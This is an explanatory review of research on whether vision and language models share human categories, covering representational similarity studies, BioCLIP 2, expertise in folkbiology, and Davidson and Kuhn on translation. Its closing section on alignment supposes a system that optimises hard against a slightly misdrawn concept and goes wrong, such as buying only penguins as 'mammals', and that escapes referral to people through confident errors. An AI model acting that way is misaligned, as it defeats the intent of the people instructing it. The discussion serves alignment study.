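Even the local trend depends on how researchers prepare the vectors, so the dispute is as much about measurement as about what the models represent. Researchers usually clip extreme values and scale each vector to length 1. At a middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, leaving out the clipping changed the correlation between model size and nearest-neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92.

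### Neighbours in larger collections

The ten nearest of 1,024 images are roughly the nearest 1 per cent, which is still quite coarse, so a car's neighbours may just be other vehicles. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, and a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images and captions, the overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap was stable when they enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion, to keep it at the nearest 1 per cent. Shi and colleagues agree that at least part of the fall comes from comparing the models at a finer scale. The "local" agreement in the Aristotelian hypothesis is therefore mostly agreement about fairly broad groups.

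Two models of the same kind, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image network, still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. CLIP learned from captions and DINOv2 did not, so vision models trained in quite different ways can make similar fine distinctions.

Koepke and colleagues also compared models on ImageNet, using long captions that Gemini wrote for each photograph. Within classes, RSA between vision and language models reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models. Across all pairs of photographs, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that vision and language models disagree most in fine structure. A detailed caption seems to convey much of what determines similarity within a class, though the captions also depended on how Gemini processed the photographs.

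### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined what 162 vision models have in common. They used 22,248 photographs, twelve for each THINGS concept, and described each model by 50 dimensions. Every photograph has a non-negative value on each dimension. For example, photographs of food might have high values on one dimension, and photographs of red objects on another.

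To see whether a dimension recurs across models, the researchers paired the 50 dimensions of one model with those of another to maximize total similarity. A dimension's universality is its average similarity to its partners in the other 161 models, corrected for chance by shuffling the photographs. A score near 0 means chance agreement, and 1 would mean every model has the same dimension. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated runs on a single model agreed at a median of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions were far from identical across models.

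The shared dimensions were mostly coarse. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78 per cent of the variation was between concepts, such as between dogs and chairs. In the least universal tenth, about 71 per cent was between photographs of the same concept. Online participants looked at the photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no common meaning or appearance in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal ones.

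This is evidence, though not proof, that many of the models' fine distinctions are spurious. Two models can contain the same information about photographs of dogs but divide it differently among their 50 dimensions, which would lower each dimension's universality. The 162 models also include 25 that learned narrow tasks such as removing noise from images. Both points may explain why Koepke and colleagues found considerable fine-scale agreement when they compared neighbours within a few strong models.

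Removing a less universal dimension damaged a model's similarity structure about as much as removing a universal one. But the universal half of each model's dimensions better predicted both human odd-one-out choices (42 against 37 per cent, with chance at 33) and activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, which is involved in recognising objects. Dimensions that models share are therefore more likely to matter to people and monkeys, though this evidence mainly concerns broad categories.

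### Agreement from shared data

Agreement between models is strong evidence about the world only if the models could have gone wrong independently. If most online photographs of wolves show snow, models trained on separate collections of online photographs may all treat snow as part of what makes a wolf, and their agreement would then reflect where people photograph wolves. Koepke and colleagues similarly note that models trained on overlapping internet data would be expected to agree about broad categories.

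Mahner and colleagues found that training data had little effect on universality. Models trained on ImageNet and on the much larger ImageNet-21K had similar scores. Seven CLIP models with the same design but trained on different collections of captioned images also had similar scores. The common dimensions are therefore unlikely to come from one particular dataset. However, all these datasets are large collections of photographs from the web, and they could reflect the same habits in how people take photographs.

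Training data did seem to matter when its content differed more. Among four models that differed only in their training images, the one trained on faces alone had a universality of 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. A better test of independence would compare models trained on images from different sources, such as web photographs and automatic wildlife cameras.

### Traits and life stages in BioCLIP 2

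Researchers can check a model's distinctions against biological facts, which do not depend on other models. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a vision model on 214 million images of living things from 952,257 taxa (species and other biological groups). They started from a CLIP model and continued contrastive training, matching each image to its scientific name, common name and place in the biological classification.

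The labels included the classification, so the model did not learn to group related species independently. Testing whether a model can do so would require training one without species names and comparing its distances between species with evolutionary trees based on DNA.

The biological labels did not include habitat, traits, life stage or sex. To test for such information, Gu and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained simple classifiers on its vectors. These are the percentages correct:

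| Task | CLIP | DINOv2 | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats of fish | 27.9 | 37.4 | 39.8 |
| Attributes in wildlife photographs | 83.4 | 83.7 | 89.1 |
| Traits of animals | 61.6 | 48.6 | 69.5 |
| Plant diseases | 22.3 | 38.6 | 40.4 |

BioCLIP 2 did best on all four tasks, but DINOv2, which didn't learn from any names, came close on habitats and plant diseases. Images alone evidently provide much of the useful information.

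Some of BioCLIP 2's success may come indirectly from the taxonomic classification used in its training. Related fish often live in similar habitats, so a model that recognises a fish's family has a good clue to its habitat. Gu and colleagues tested this on a smaller dataset by training with scientific names alone, and accuracy on habitats fell by only 1.3 per cent. But a scientific name includes the genus, so the test did not remove all information about relatedness.

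Life stage and sex are a better test of fine structure because they vary within a species, so distinctions based on them refine the species category. Gu and colleagues trained classifiers to tell juveniles from adults and males from females. They also trained a classifier to recognise species from one life stage or sex and tested it on the other. As the training set grew from 1 million to 214 million images, the model became better both at telling these groups apart and at recognising their shared species.

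The shape of the representation explains how both can improve. Suppose the labels for two species have the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). An adult of the first species could be at (1, 0, 0.3) and a juvenile at (1, 0, −0.3). Both have the same cosine with each label, so the third number can record age without making the species harder to identify. The researchers measured how much of the real difference between juveniles and adults lay in the directions that separate species:

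ρ = ‖UᵀD‖² / ‖D‖²

D contains the differences within species, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions that span the species averages. A ρ of 0 would mean that differences within species are completely separate from differences between species. As the training set grew, ρ fell.

Gu and colleagues also proved that, when species are well separated, the contrastive loss hardly constrains variation perpendicular to the differences between them. This explains why such variation can survive training, but not why it should be biological. The third number in the example could represent lighting instead of age with as little effect on the loss.

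The experiments show that real biological differences are present in the model's fine structure, but not that they dominate it. A classifier trained on labelled examples can find a useful direction even if most of the variation comes from something else. The claim that the model was not taught these differences also needs some qualification. The original CLIP model learned from web captions, and Gu and colleagues added 26 million captioned web images to the new training set. Some of those captions may well have mentioned habitats, young animals or sexes.

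### Shortcuts and fragile features

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data only because of how the data were collected. Suppose 90 per cent of wolf photographs and 10 per cent of dog photographs show snow, with equal numbers of each animal. A network that relies only on snow is right 90 per cent of the time, while one that relies on the animals' ears might be right 85 per cent of the time. Training therefore favours snow, and the snow network also scores higher on new photographs from the same source. On photographs from a zoo without snow, the snow network labels every wolf a dog, while the other does as well as before.

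A shortcut can also pass the other two tests. Models trained on similar photographs will share it, and snow does predict facts such as climate and habitat. The BioCLIP 2 experiment on fish habitats raises the same problem. If photographs of freshwater fish more often show riverbanks, a classifier could use the background without learning anything about the fish.

Other features belong to the object but are easily lost. The fine texture of fur may distinguish two breeds in sharp photographs, but compressing the files can remove it. A network that relies on this texture will then fail, even though the breeds' fur really does differ. A distinction that fails in a new setting is therefore unreliable there, but it may still be real. This matters for comparisons with people because vision models rely more on texture relative to shape than people do, as Mahner and colleagues note from earlier work.

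BioCLIP 2's results on species recognition include a demanding change of setting. Camera traps are automatic cameras that photograph passing animals, often at awkward angles or in poor light. The table gives accuracy when a classifier had one labelled image per species:

| Images | DINOv2 | BioCLIP 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American birds | 55.4 | 82.4 | 27.0 |
| Camera traps | 47.7 | 48.1 | 0.4 |

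With five labelled images per species, the advantage was 18.7 points on birds and 0.9 on camera traps, even though BioCLIP 2's training data included more than 600,000 camera-trap images, which should have helped it. Much of what helps BioCLIP 2 distinguish birds in ordinary photographs may therefore help little with camera-trap images. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests differ in their animals as well as their cameras.

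Without any labelled examples, BioCLIP 2 identified 53.9 per cent of the camera-trap images, compared with 31.7 per cent for its predecessor, BioCLIP. It could do this only by matching images to species names, so the gain shows that the link between names and appearance carries over to the new setting. BioCLIP 2's advantage over DINOv2 almost disappeared in the test with one labelled image, which is more informative about similarity itself.

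Mahner and colleagues also replaced the THINGS photographs with ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied viewpoints in cluttered rooms. The ranking of models by universality stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.81. This ranking averages over all 50 dimensions of each model, so it does not show which individual distinctions persisted. AligNet's gains on ImageNet-A suggest that human judgments can make some distinctions more robust, but those gains are in recognising classes, not in ordering photographs within them.

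A direct test of a fine distinction would change one thing at a time. Researchers could photograph the same dachshunds at different ages, against several backgrounds and with different cameras. If the network still grouped the photographs by age, lighting and background could not explain the grouping.

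## Refining human concepts or dividing the world differently

Even a distinction that holds across backgrounds and cameras may not refine a human concept. For example, whether an animal lives in water is a real difference that separates seals from horses and ducks from hens. It can subdivide the categories *mammal* and *bird*, but it can just as easily group seals with ducks, across the two categories.

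### Eight animals and three ways to depart from people

A partition divides a set of items into groups so that each item belongs to exactly one group. One partition refines another if each of its groups lies inside a single group of the other.

Take four mammals (horse, wolf, seal, otter) and four birds (hen, eagle, duck, penguin), and suppose that people simply divide them into mammals and birds. A network could depart from this division in three ways:

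| Network's division | Groups | Pairs it puts together that people separate | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | horse, wolf / seal, otter / hen, eagle / duck, penguin | 0 of 4 | 0 bits |
| Cross-cutting | horse, wolf, hen, eagle / seal, otter, duck, penguin | 8 of 12 | 1 bit |
| Redrawn boundary | horse, wolf, seal, otter, penguin / hen, eagle, duck | 4 of 13 | 0.45 bits |

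The last column is the conditional entropy:

H(C | F) = −Σ p(c, f) log₂ p(c | f)

Here c is the human category and f is the network's group. The result measures how unsure one still is whether an animal is a mammal or a bird after learning its group. It is a full bit for the cross-cutting division because each of those groups is half mammals and half birds. The redrawn boundary also straddles the human one because it puts the penguin among the mammals, but that single exception would correct it, whereas no short list of exceptions would correct the cross-cutting division.

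Grouping things by similarity usually produces groups within groups, which form a tree. One tree refines another if it contains every group in the other tree, and possibly more. Suppose people divide a set of animals into mammals and birds. Network X makes the same division, then separates land animals from water animals within each group. Network Y separates land animals from water animals first, then mammals from birds. Both networks end with the same four groups, but only X refines the human division, because Y has no group that contains all the mammals and nothing else.

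Odd-one-out choices reveal this difference only if the triplets mix the two categories. The eight animals make 56 triplets, of which 48 contain both mammals and birds. X's choices match people's on all 48, whereas Y's match on 16, the number expected from guessing. Given a horse, a seal and a hen, for example, Y pairs the horse with the hen because both live on land. On the eight triplets from a single category, X and Y make identical choices. A good fine-grained score alone therefore can't show that a network refines human categories.

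### Fine disagreement inside shared categories

A network Z might separate mammals from birds but pair the horse with the seal, the wolf with the otter, the hen with the penguin and the eagle with the duck. Z would match people on all 48 mixed triplets, and its groups would refine the division into mammals and birds.

But people also judge similarity within each category. If they pair land animals with land animals and water animals with water animals, Z's answers differ from theirs on all eight single-category triplets. Z then refines the coarse human division but conflicts with the finer one. Agreeing with people on the coarse division is therefore not enough to refine everything they distinguish. A network also has to match their settled answers within categories and add distinctions only where people have no settled answer.

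To tell these cases apart, researchers would need many answers to each fine-grained triplet, and several photographs of each item:

| | Most people give the same answer | People have no shared answer |
|---|---|---|
| Network's answer is stable across photographs | Shared structure if it matches people, a rival arrangement if not | Possible refinement |
| Network's answer changes with the photograph | The network lacks a distinction that people make | Neither has a stable distinction |

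The number of answers matters because small groups often agree by chance. If people had no preference among the three images, at least four out of five would still pick the same image about 14 per cent of the time. With thirty people, 80 per cent agreement would arise by chance less than once in a million triplets. Researchers would also need several answers from each person to separate stable habits from noise.

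Levels has only five answers for each triplet, too few to sort triplets this way, but its scores are still evidence against pure refinement. A network that only added distinctions would match the majority on every settled triplet and do about as well as a person on the rest, so it should score at or above the human ceiling. The realigned networks still score below the ceiling on fine-grained triplets, so they probably contradict some settled human judgments.

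### Where expertise adds distinctions

Experts also make distinctions that most people do not. In the clearest cases, these fall inside the ordinary categories.

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, studied twelve dog experts and twelve birdwatchers, all with at least ten years' experience. Each group served as novices for the other group's animals. Participants had two minutes to list the characteristics of each category, such as *animal*, *bird* and *robin*. A feature counted as new at a level only if the same person had not listed it for a broader category, so "has wings" counted for *bird* but not again for *robin*.

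Adding up the averages for behaviour, body parts, and size or colour gives these numbers of new features:

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| *Dog* or *bird* | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| Particular breeds or species | 7.9 | 5.8 |

The experts' additional knowledge was almost entirely about particular breeds and species, and they used it readily. Birdwatchers named pictures of birds by species 74 per cent of the time, and dog experts named dogs by breed 40 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for people outside their own field. In another experiment, experts recognised an animal as a robin or a beagle as fast as they recognised it as a bird or a dog.

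The kind of knowledge experts had depended on what they did. Birdwatchers listed more behavioural features for each species than novices did (5.1 against 3.2), while dog experts listed about as many behavioural features as novices but more features of body parts. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that naming breeds quickly matters less to people who train and groom dogs than naming species does to birdwatchers.

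These results fit refinement, since a robin remains a bird however much one knows about robins, but they don't establish it, because a list of features does not show which species experts consider most alike. Expertise can change how people organize the members of a category even when everyone agrees on what belongs to it. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees on how good an example of a tree each was. The two groups structured the category differently, and the best examples were not the trees most similar to the others in either group.

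### Where experts regroup by use or ecology

Medin, Ross and colleagues propose in *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish* that whether expertise refines or reorganises a person's categories depends on the person's goals. Experience should bring an expert's groups closer to the scientific classification if the expert's goals follow it, and move them further from it if the goals cut across it.

Birdwatchers aim to identify species, and their groupings of birds match the scientific classification more closely than novices' do. Commercial fishermen, by contrast, followed the scientific classification less closely than novices did when sorting sea fish. Tree experts showed both patterns in a 1997 study by Medin, Lynch, Coley and Atran. Taxonomists and park maintenance workers stayed fairly close to the scientific classification, but landscapers tended to group trees by their use in landscaping.

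Medin and colleagues then compared two groups of expert anglers in Wisconsin, sixteen Menominee (a Native American people) and sixteen from the European-American majority. The groups fished for much the same species with the same methods, and averaged about four decades of experience. The researchers gave them the names of 44 kinds of fish and asked them to group the ones that "go together by nature".

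The resulting groups overlapped a lot, and each group's average sorting correlated with the scientific classification to nearly the same degree (0.62 for the majority experts and 0.60 for the Menominee). The explanations differed much more:

| Reason for a group | Majority experts | Menominee experts |
|---|---|---|
| Family or body form | 62% | 33% |
| Ecology, such as living in rivers | 6% | 40% |
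| Use, such as game fish or bait | 32% | 27% |

Menominee experts tended to place trout near suckers and other river fish, while majority experts placed them near other desirable fish. Four Menominee experts declined to merge or split their groups. Most of the four had sorted by ecology, which often cuts across biological families. Sorting this way is the human equivalent of network Y, though only as a tendency.

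Expertise doesn't explain the ecological groups. In follow-up work, Menominee anglers with less expertise mentioned ecology about as often as the experts did. Among majority anglers, experts gave reasons based on family or form more often than the less expert did (62 per cent against 41), and reasons based on use less often.

The groups also seemed to have similar knowledge. When Medin and colleagues asked experts to sort the fish by habitat, they found no reliable difference between the groups. In another task, experts had to say quickly how one species affected another. On 34 pairs, Menominee experts reported an average of 28.3 relations and majority experts 17.3. In a slower version of the task about a year later, the averages were 32.6 and 29.3. The researchers conclude that the groups shared most of their knowledge but differed in which parts came to mind first.

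A person's first answer can leave out arrangements that the same person could easily produce. An angler, for example, can regroup fish by habitat when asked. A network with one fixed vector per image cannot switch groupings in this way.

*Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, describes an experiment (Shafto and Coley, 2003) that shows this switching. Commercial fishermen and students saw a pair of sea creatures that shared either an unspecified property or a new disease, and chose which other creatures would also have it. Students relied on general similarity for both questions. The fishermen did the same for the unspecified property, but for the disease they used the food chain. They were more likely than average to extend the disease to animals that eat the infected species, but not to animals that the infected species eats. This makes causal sense because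 a predator can catch a disease from its prey.

In a similar experiment about composers, musicians relied on general similarity when they had to answer quickly. With more time, their answers no longer followed it reliably. The groups had only about a dozen people each, but the result suggests that experts keep the ordinary classification and add others that take more effort to use.

Human experts also regroup animals in unfamiliar ways, so an unfamiliar grouping is not by itself a sign that a network's representation is alien. Experts can usually say what their groups have in common and what the groups are for. But researchers have to work out for themselves what a network's groups have in common, and there may be no shared property that people recognise.

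### Davidson and the limits of untranslatability

The philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether the idea of a completely alien way of dividing the world makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he took the usual test of whether speakers have a different conceptual scheme to be whether we can translate their language into ours. He argued that if we could translate none of it, we would have no grounds for treating their sounds as language, and so no grounds for attributing concepts to them.

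Partial failure of translation is more plausible than total failure, but Davidson thought it gave little support to the idea of separate conceptual schemes. To interpret other people, we have to assume that they are right about most ordinary things. We can identify particular disagreements only once we assume this, and we can often describe them as differences in either belief or word use. If a companion points at one type of sailing boat and uses the name of a similar type, she may have misjudged the position of a mast or she may use the word differently, and we can't tell which from that remark alone.

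Vision networks are mostly examples of the partial case. They usually group photographs of the same object class together, which gives us plenty of common ground for interpreting the rest. Suppose a network labels dogs in snow as wolves. We could say that it has the human category *wolf* but recognises wolves unreliably, or that it has a different category, something like "wolf-like animal in snow". Davidson's argument suggests that the choice may partly be about how we describe the network. Either way, the network will mislabel the same photographs, and we can predict which ones by testing it with other backgrounds.

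Davidson's argument can't show that every distinction in a network must be translatable, because it concerns speakers, whose words we interpret by working out what they believe. A vector isn't a claim about the world, and researchers can measure the distances between vectors without interpreting them. A network could therefore contain a direction that affects its classifications but has no human name, though Davidson's argument gives us a reason to hesitate before calling that direction a concept.

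Concepts can also translate well between groups whose knowledge differs greatly. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) compared the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala, who know their forest well, with American students, who knew little about plants and animals. Both groups were confident that members of categories such as *oak* or *trout* would share an unknown property, and much less confident about *tree* or *fish*. The researchers suspect that the students relied on language, because names like "red oak" imply that oaks form a kind. A network trained on labels or captions might likewise follow human category boundaries without much of the knowledge that makes those categories useful to people.

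### Kuhn and overlapping kinds

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, gave a more specific account of how classifications can clash. In later work such as *The Road Since Structure* (1991), he argued that two kinds in a single taxonomy can't share members unless one contains the other. Dogs and mammals can share members because all dogs are mammals, but nothing can be both a dog and a cat.

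On this view, translation fails when a kind in one taxonomy overlaps a kind in the other but neither contains the other. In Ptolemy's astronomy, the planets included the Sun and the Moon but not the Earth. Copernicus added the Earth and removed the Sun and the Moon. We can't add Ptolemy's *planet* to our vocabulary as another kind of heavenly body, because the two classifications support conflicting expectations about the same objects. Kuhn thought a historian could still understand both systems by learning each and keeping them apart, as a bilingual person does with two languages.

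Refinement passes Kuhn's test because every new group falls inside an old one. The redrawn boundary fails it because a kind consisting of four mammals and a penguin overlaps *bird*, and neither contains the other.

The cross-cutting division is less straightforward, because people also use *water animal* and *bird* without confusion, though the two overlap and neither contains the other. Kuhn later limited his rule to terms that compete with one another, so that *horse* may overlap with *male* but not with *cow*. The fish experts' groupings fit this limited rule, because the experts could group fish by family for one purpose and by habitat for another.

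A clash therefore depends on how a system uses its groups, as well as on their shape. A system that uses one set of distances for every inference has to trade off groupings that people would keep for separate purposes. The unmodified ViT-B placed lizards near plants that share their colour or texture, which is reasonable as a record of appearance. But if a classifier used the same distances to learn what is alive and can move, it could wrongly extend what it had learned about a leaf to a lizard.

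### Testing translation on people

Researchers can also measure whether people can understand a network's distinctions. Colin and colleagues measured this for six vision networks. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, had learned from labels. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which are general-purpose networks that developers adapt to many tasks.

A single number in a network's vector often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder for each network. This is a second, smaller network that rewrites each vector as a combination of 38 features from a set of either 3,840 or 7,680. They selected the features from each network that contributed most to classifying 559 photographs.

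Participants saw an artificial image that strongly activates a feature, nine photographs that do the same, and heat maps of where in each photograph the feature was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph, while others described it in words. The researchers scored each description by how well it fitted the photographs, as measured by CLIP, and how well it agreed with other people's descriptions of the same feature. After quality checks, about 13,400 responses from 377 people remained.

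| Network | Location score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 |

People could locate features from every network much better than chance, which is further evidence against the idea that these features can't be translated into human concepts at all. But their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since they were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located least accurately.

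The researchers then compared these scores with how closely each network matched human similarity judgments. The table shows the correlations across the six networks, with p-values in brackets:

| Human judgments | Location | Fit of descriptions | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse: THINGS | 0.84 (0.036) | 0.85 (0.030) | 0.85 (0.03) |
| Coarse: Levels | 0.71 (0.110) | 0.60 (0.205) | 0.60 (0.21) |
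| Class-boundary: Levels | 0.58 (0.223) | 0.72 (0.110) | 0.42 (0.402) |
| Fine: Levels | 0.20 (0.705) | 0.26 (0.617) | −0.06 (0.915) |
| Fine: NIGHTS | −0.41 (0.418) | −0.47 (0.347) | −0.33 (0.523) |

Colin and colleagues conclude that only coarse agreement is associated with better understanding. The last two coarse figures in the third column repeat those in the second column, and in their text they describe only the first two THINGS correlations as significant, so there may be a copying error.

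Six networks are too few to support the contrast between coarse and fine. A standard approximation gives 95 per cent intervals of about 0.09 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.84 and −0.73 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.20, so fine-grained agreement could matter just as much. None of the significant results would remain significant after a simple correction for fifteen tests. Colin and colleagues acknowledge the small number of networks and note that coarse agreement may accompany other properties. One of these is how concentrated a feature's activity is in one part of the image, which correlated with the three measures at 0.82 to 0.99.

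The scores that Muttenthaler and colleagues reported for unmodified networks also conflict with the link between coarse agreement and understanding. On coarse Levels triplets, their order from worst to best was ViT-B, ViT-S, SigLIP and DINOv2, the exact reverse of how well people located these networks' features. The rank correlation would be negative wherever CLIP and DINOv3 fell in that order. The two groups may have used different versions of the networks, different layers or different ways of computing similarity. Until someone resolves this conflict, the link is a promising hypothesis with weak support.

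### Natural abstractions and hard optimisation

Some researchers see shared concepts as a reason for optimism about AI. In 2021, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), set out the natural abstraction hypothesis. It starts from the observation that most details of an object have little effect on anything far away. Predicting how a car will affect traffic requires knowing its position and speed, not the arrangement of its atoms. If a fairly small summary captures the information that matters at a distance, many different learners should discover much the same summaries, and Wentworth expects human concepts to be among them.

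For alignment, this would mean that a capable system already represents much of what people care about. Developers would still have to direct it towards the right concepts, but wouldn't have to build them from nothing. A linear transformation easily brings out broad human categories in CLIP, and independently trained models partly agree with each other, which is encouraging. But these models learned from people's photographs and captions, so they did not arrive at the categories independently.

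The main reply is that even when a system shares human concepts, differences in where it draws their boundaries can matter. Suppose a system uses the redrawn boundary from the eight animals, and someone instructs it to stock an island with as many mammals as a fixed budget allows. If penguins are the cheapest animals it classifies as mammals, it will buy only penguins. None of the animals it buys will be mammals, even though it classifies seven of the eight animals correctly.

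The danger grows as a system searches more options. Suppose one option in 1,000 is an error that scores higher than any correct option. A system that picks at random goes wrong 0.1 per cent of the time. If it takes the highest-scoring of 1,000 random options, it goes wrong 63 per cent of the time, and with 10,000 options it almost always goes wrong. An average agreement score, like those for Levels or THINGS, measures something close to performance on random picks.

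A network can agree with people on ordinary photographs but disagree completely on the images that score highest. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune reported in 2015 that they could optimise images until a network assigned them to a familiar class with over 99 per cent confidence, although people saw nothing recognisable in them. Colin and colleagues warned their participants that the images generated to activate a feature could look bizarre.

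Not every fine-grained disagreement carries this risk, which depends on the system's goal as much as on its representation. If a network refines a human category, developers can merge its groups and recover the original boundary. Network Z's unusual pairs would do no harm in a system that only has to count mammals, but they would matter in one that has to find the animal most like a wolf, because Z would return an otter.

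The reply also assumes that the system searches hard and that nobody checks the result. Developers can limit the search, or have the system refer cases near a boundary to people. Referral requires the system to be uncertain about the same cases as people, and AligNet did bring networks' uncertainty closer to people's on ordinary photographs. But networks classified the images that Nguyen and colleagues produced with very high confidence, so a system that referred only uncertain cases would not have referred these.
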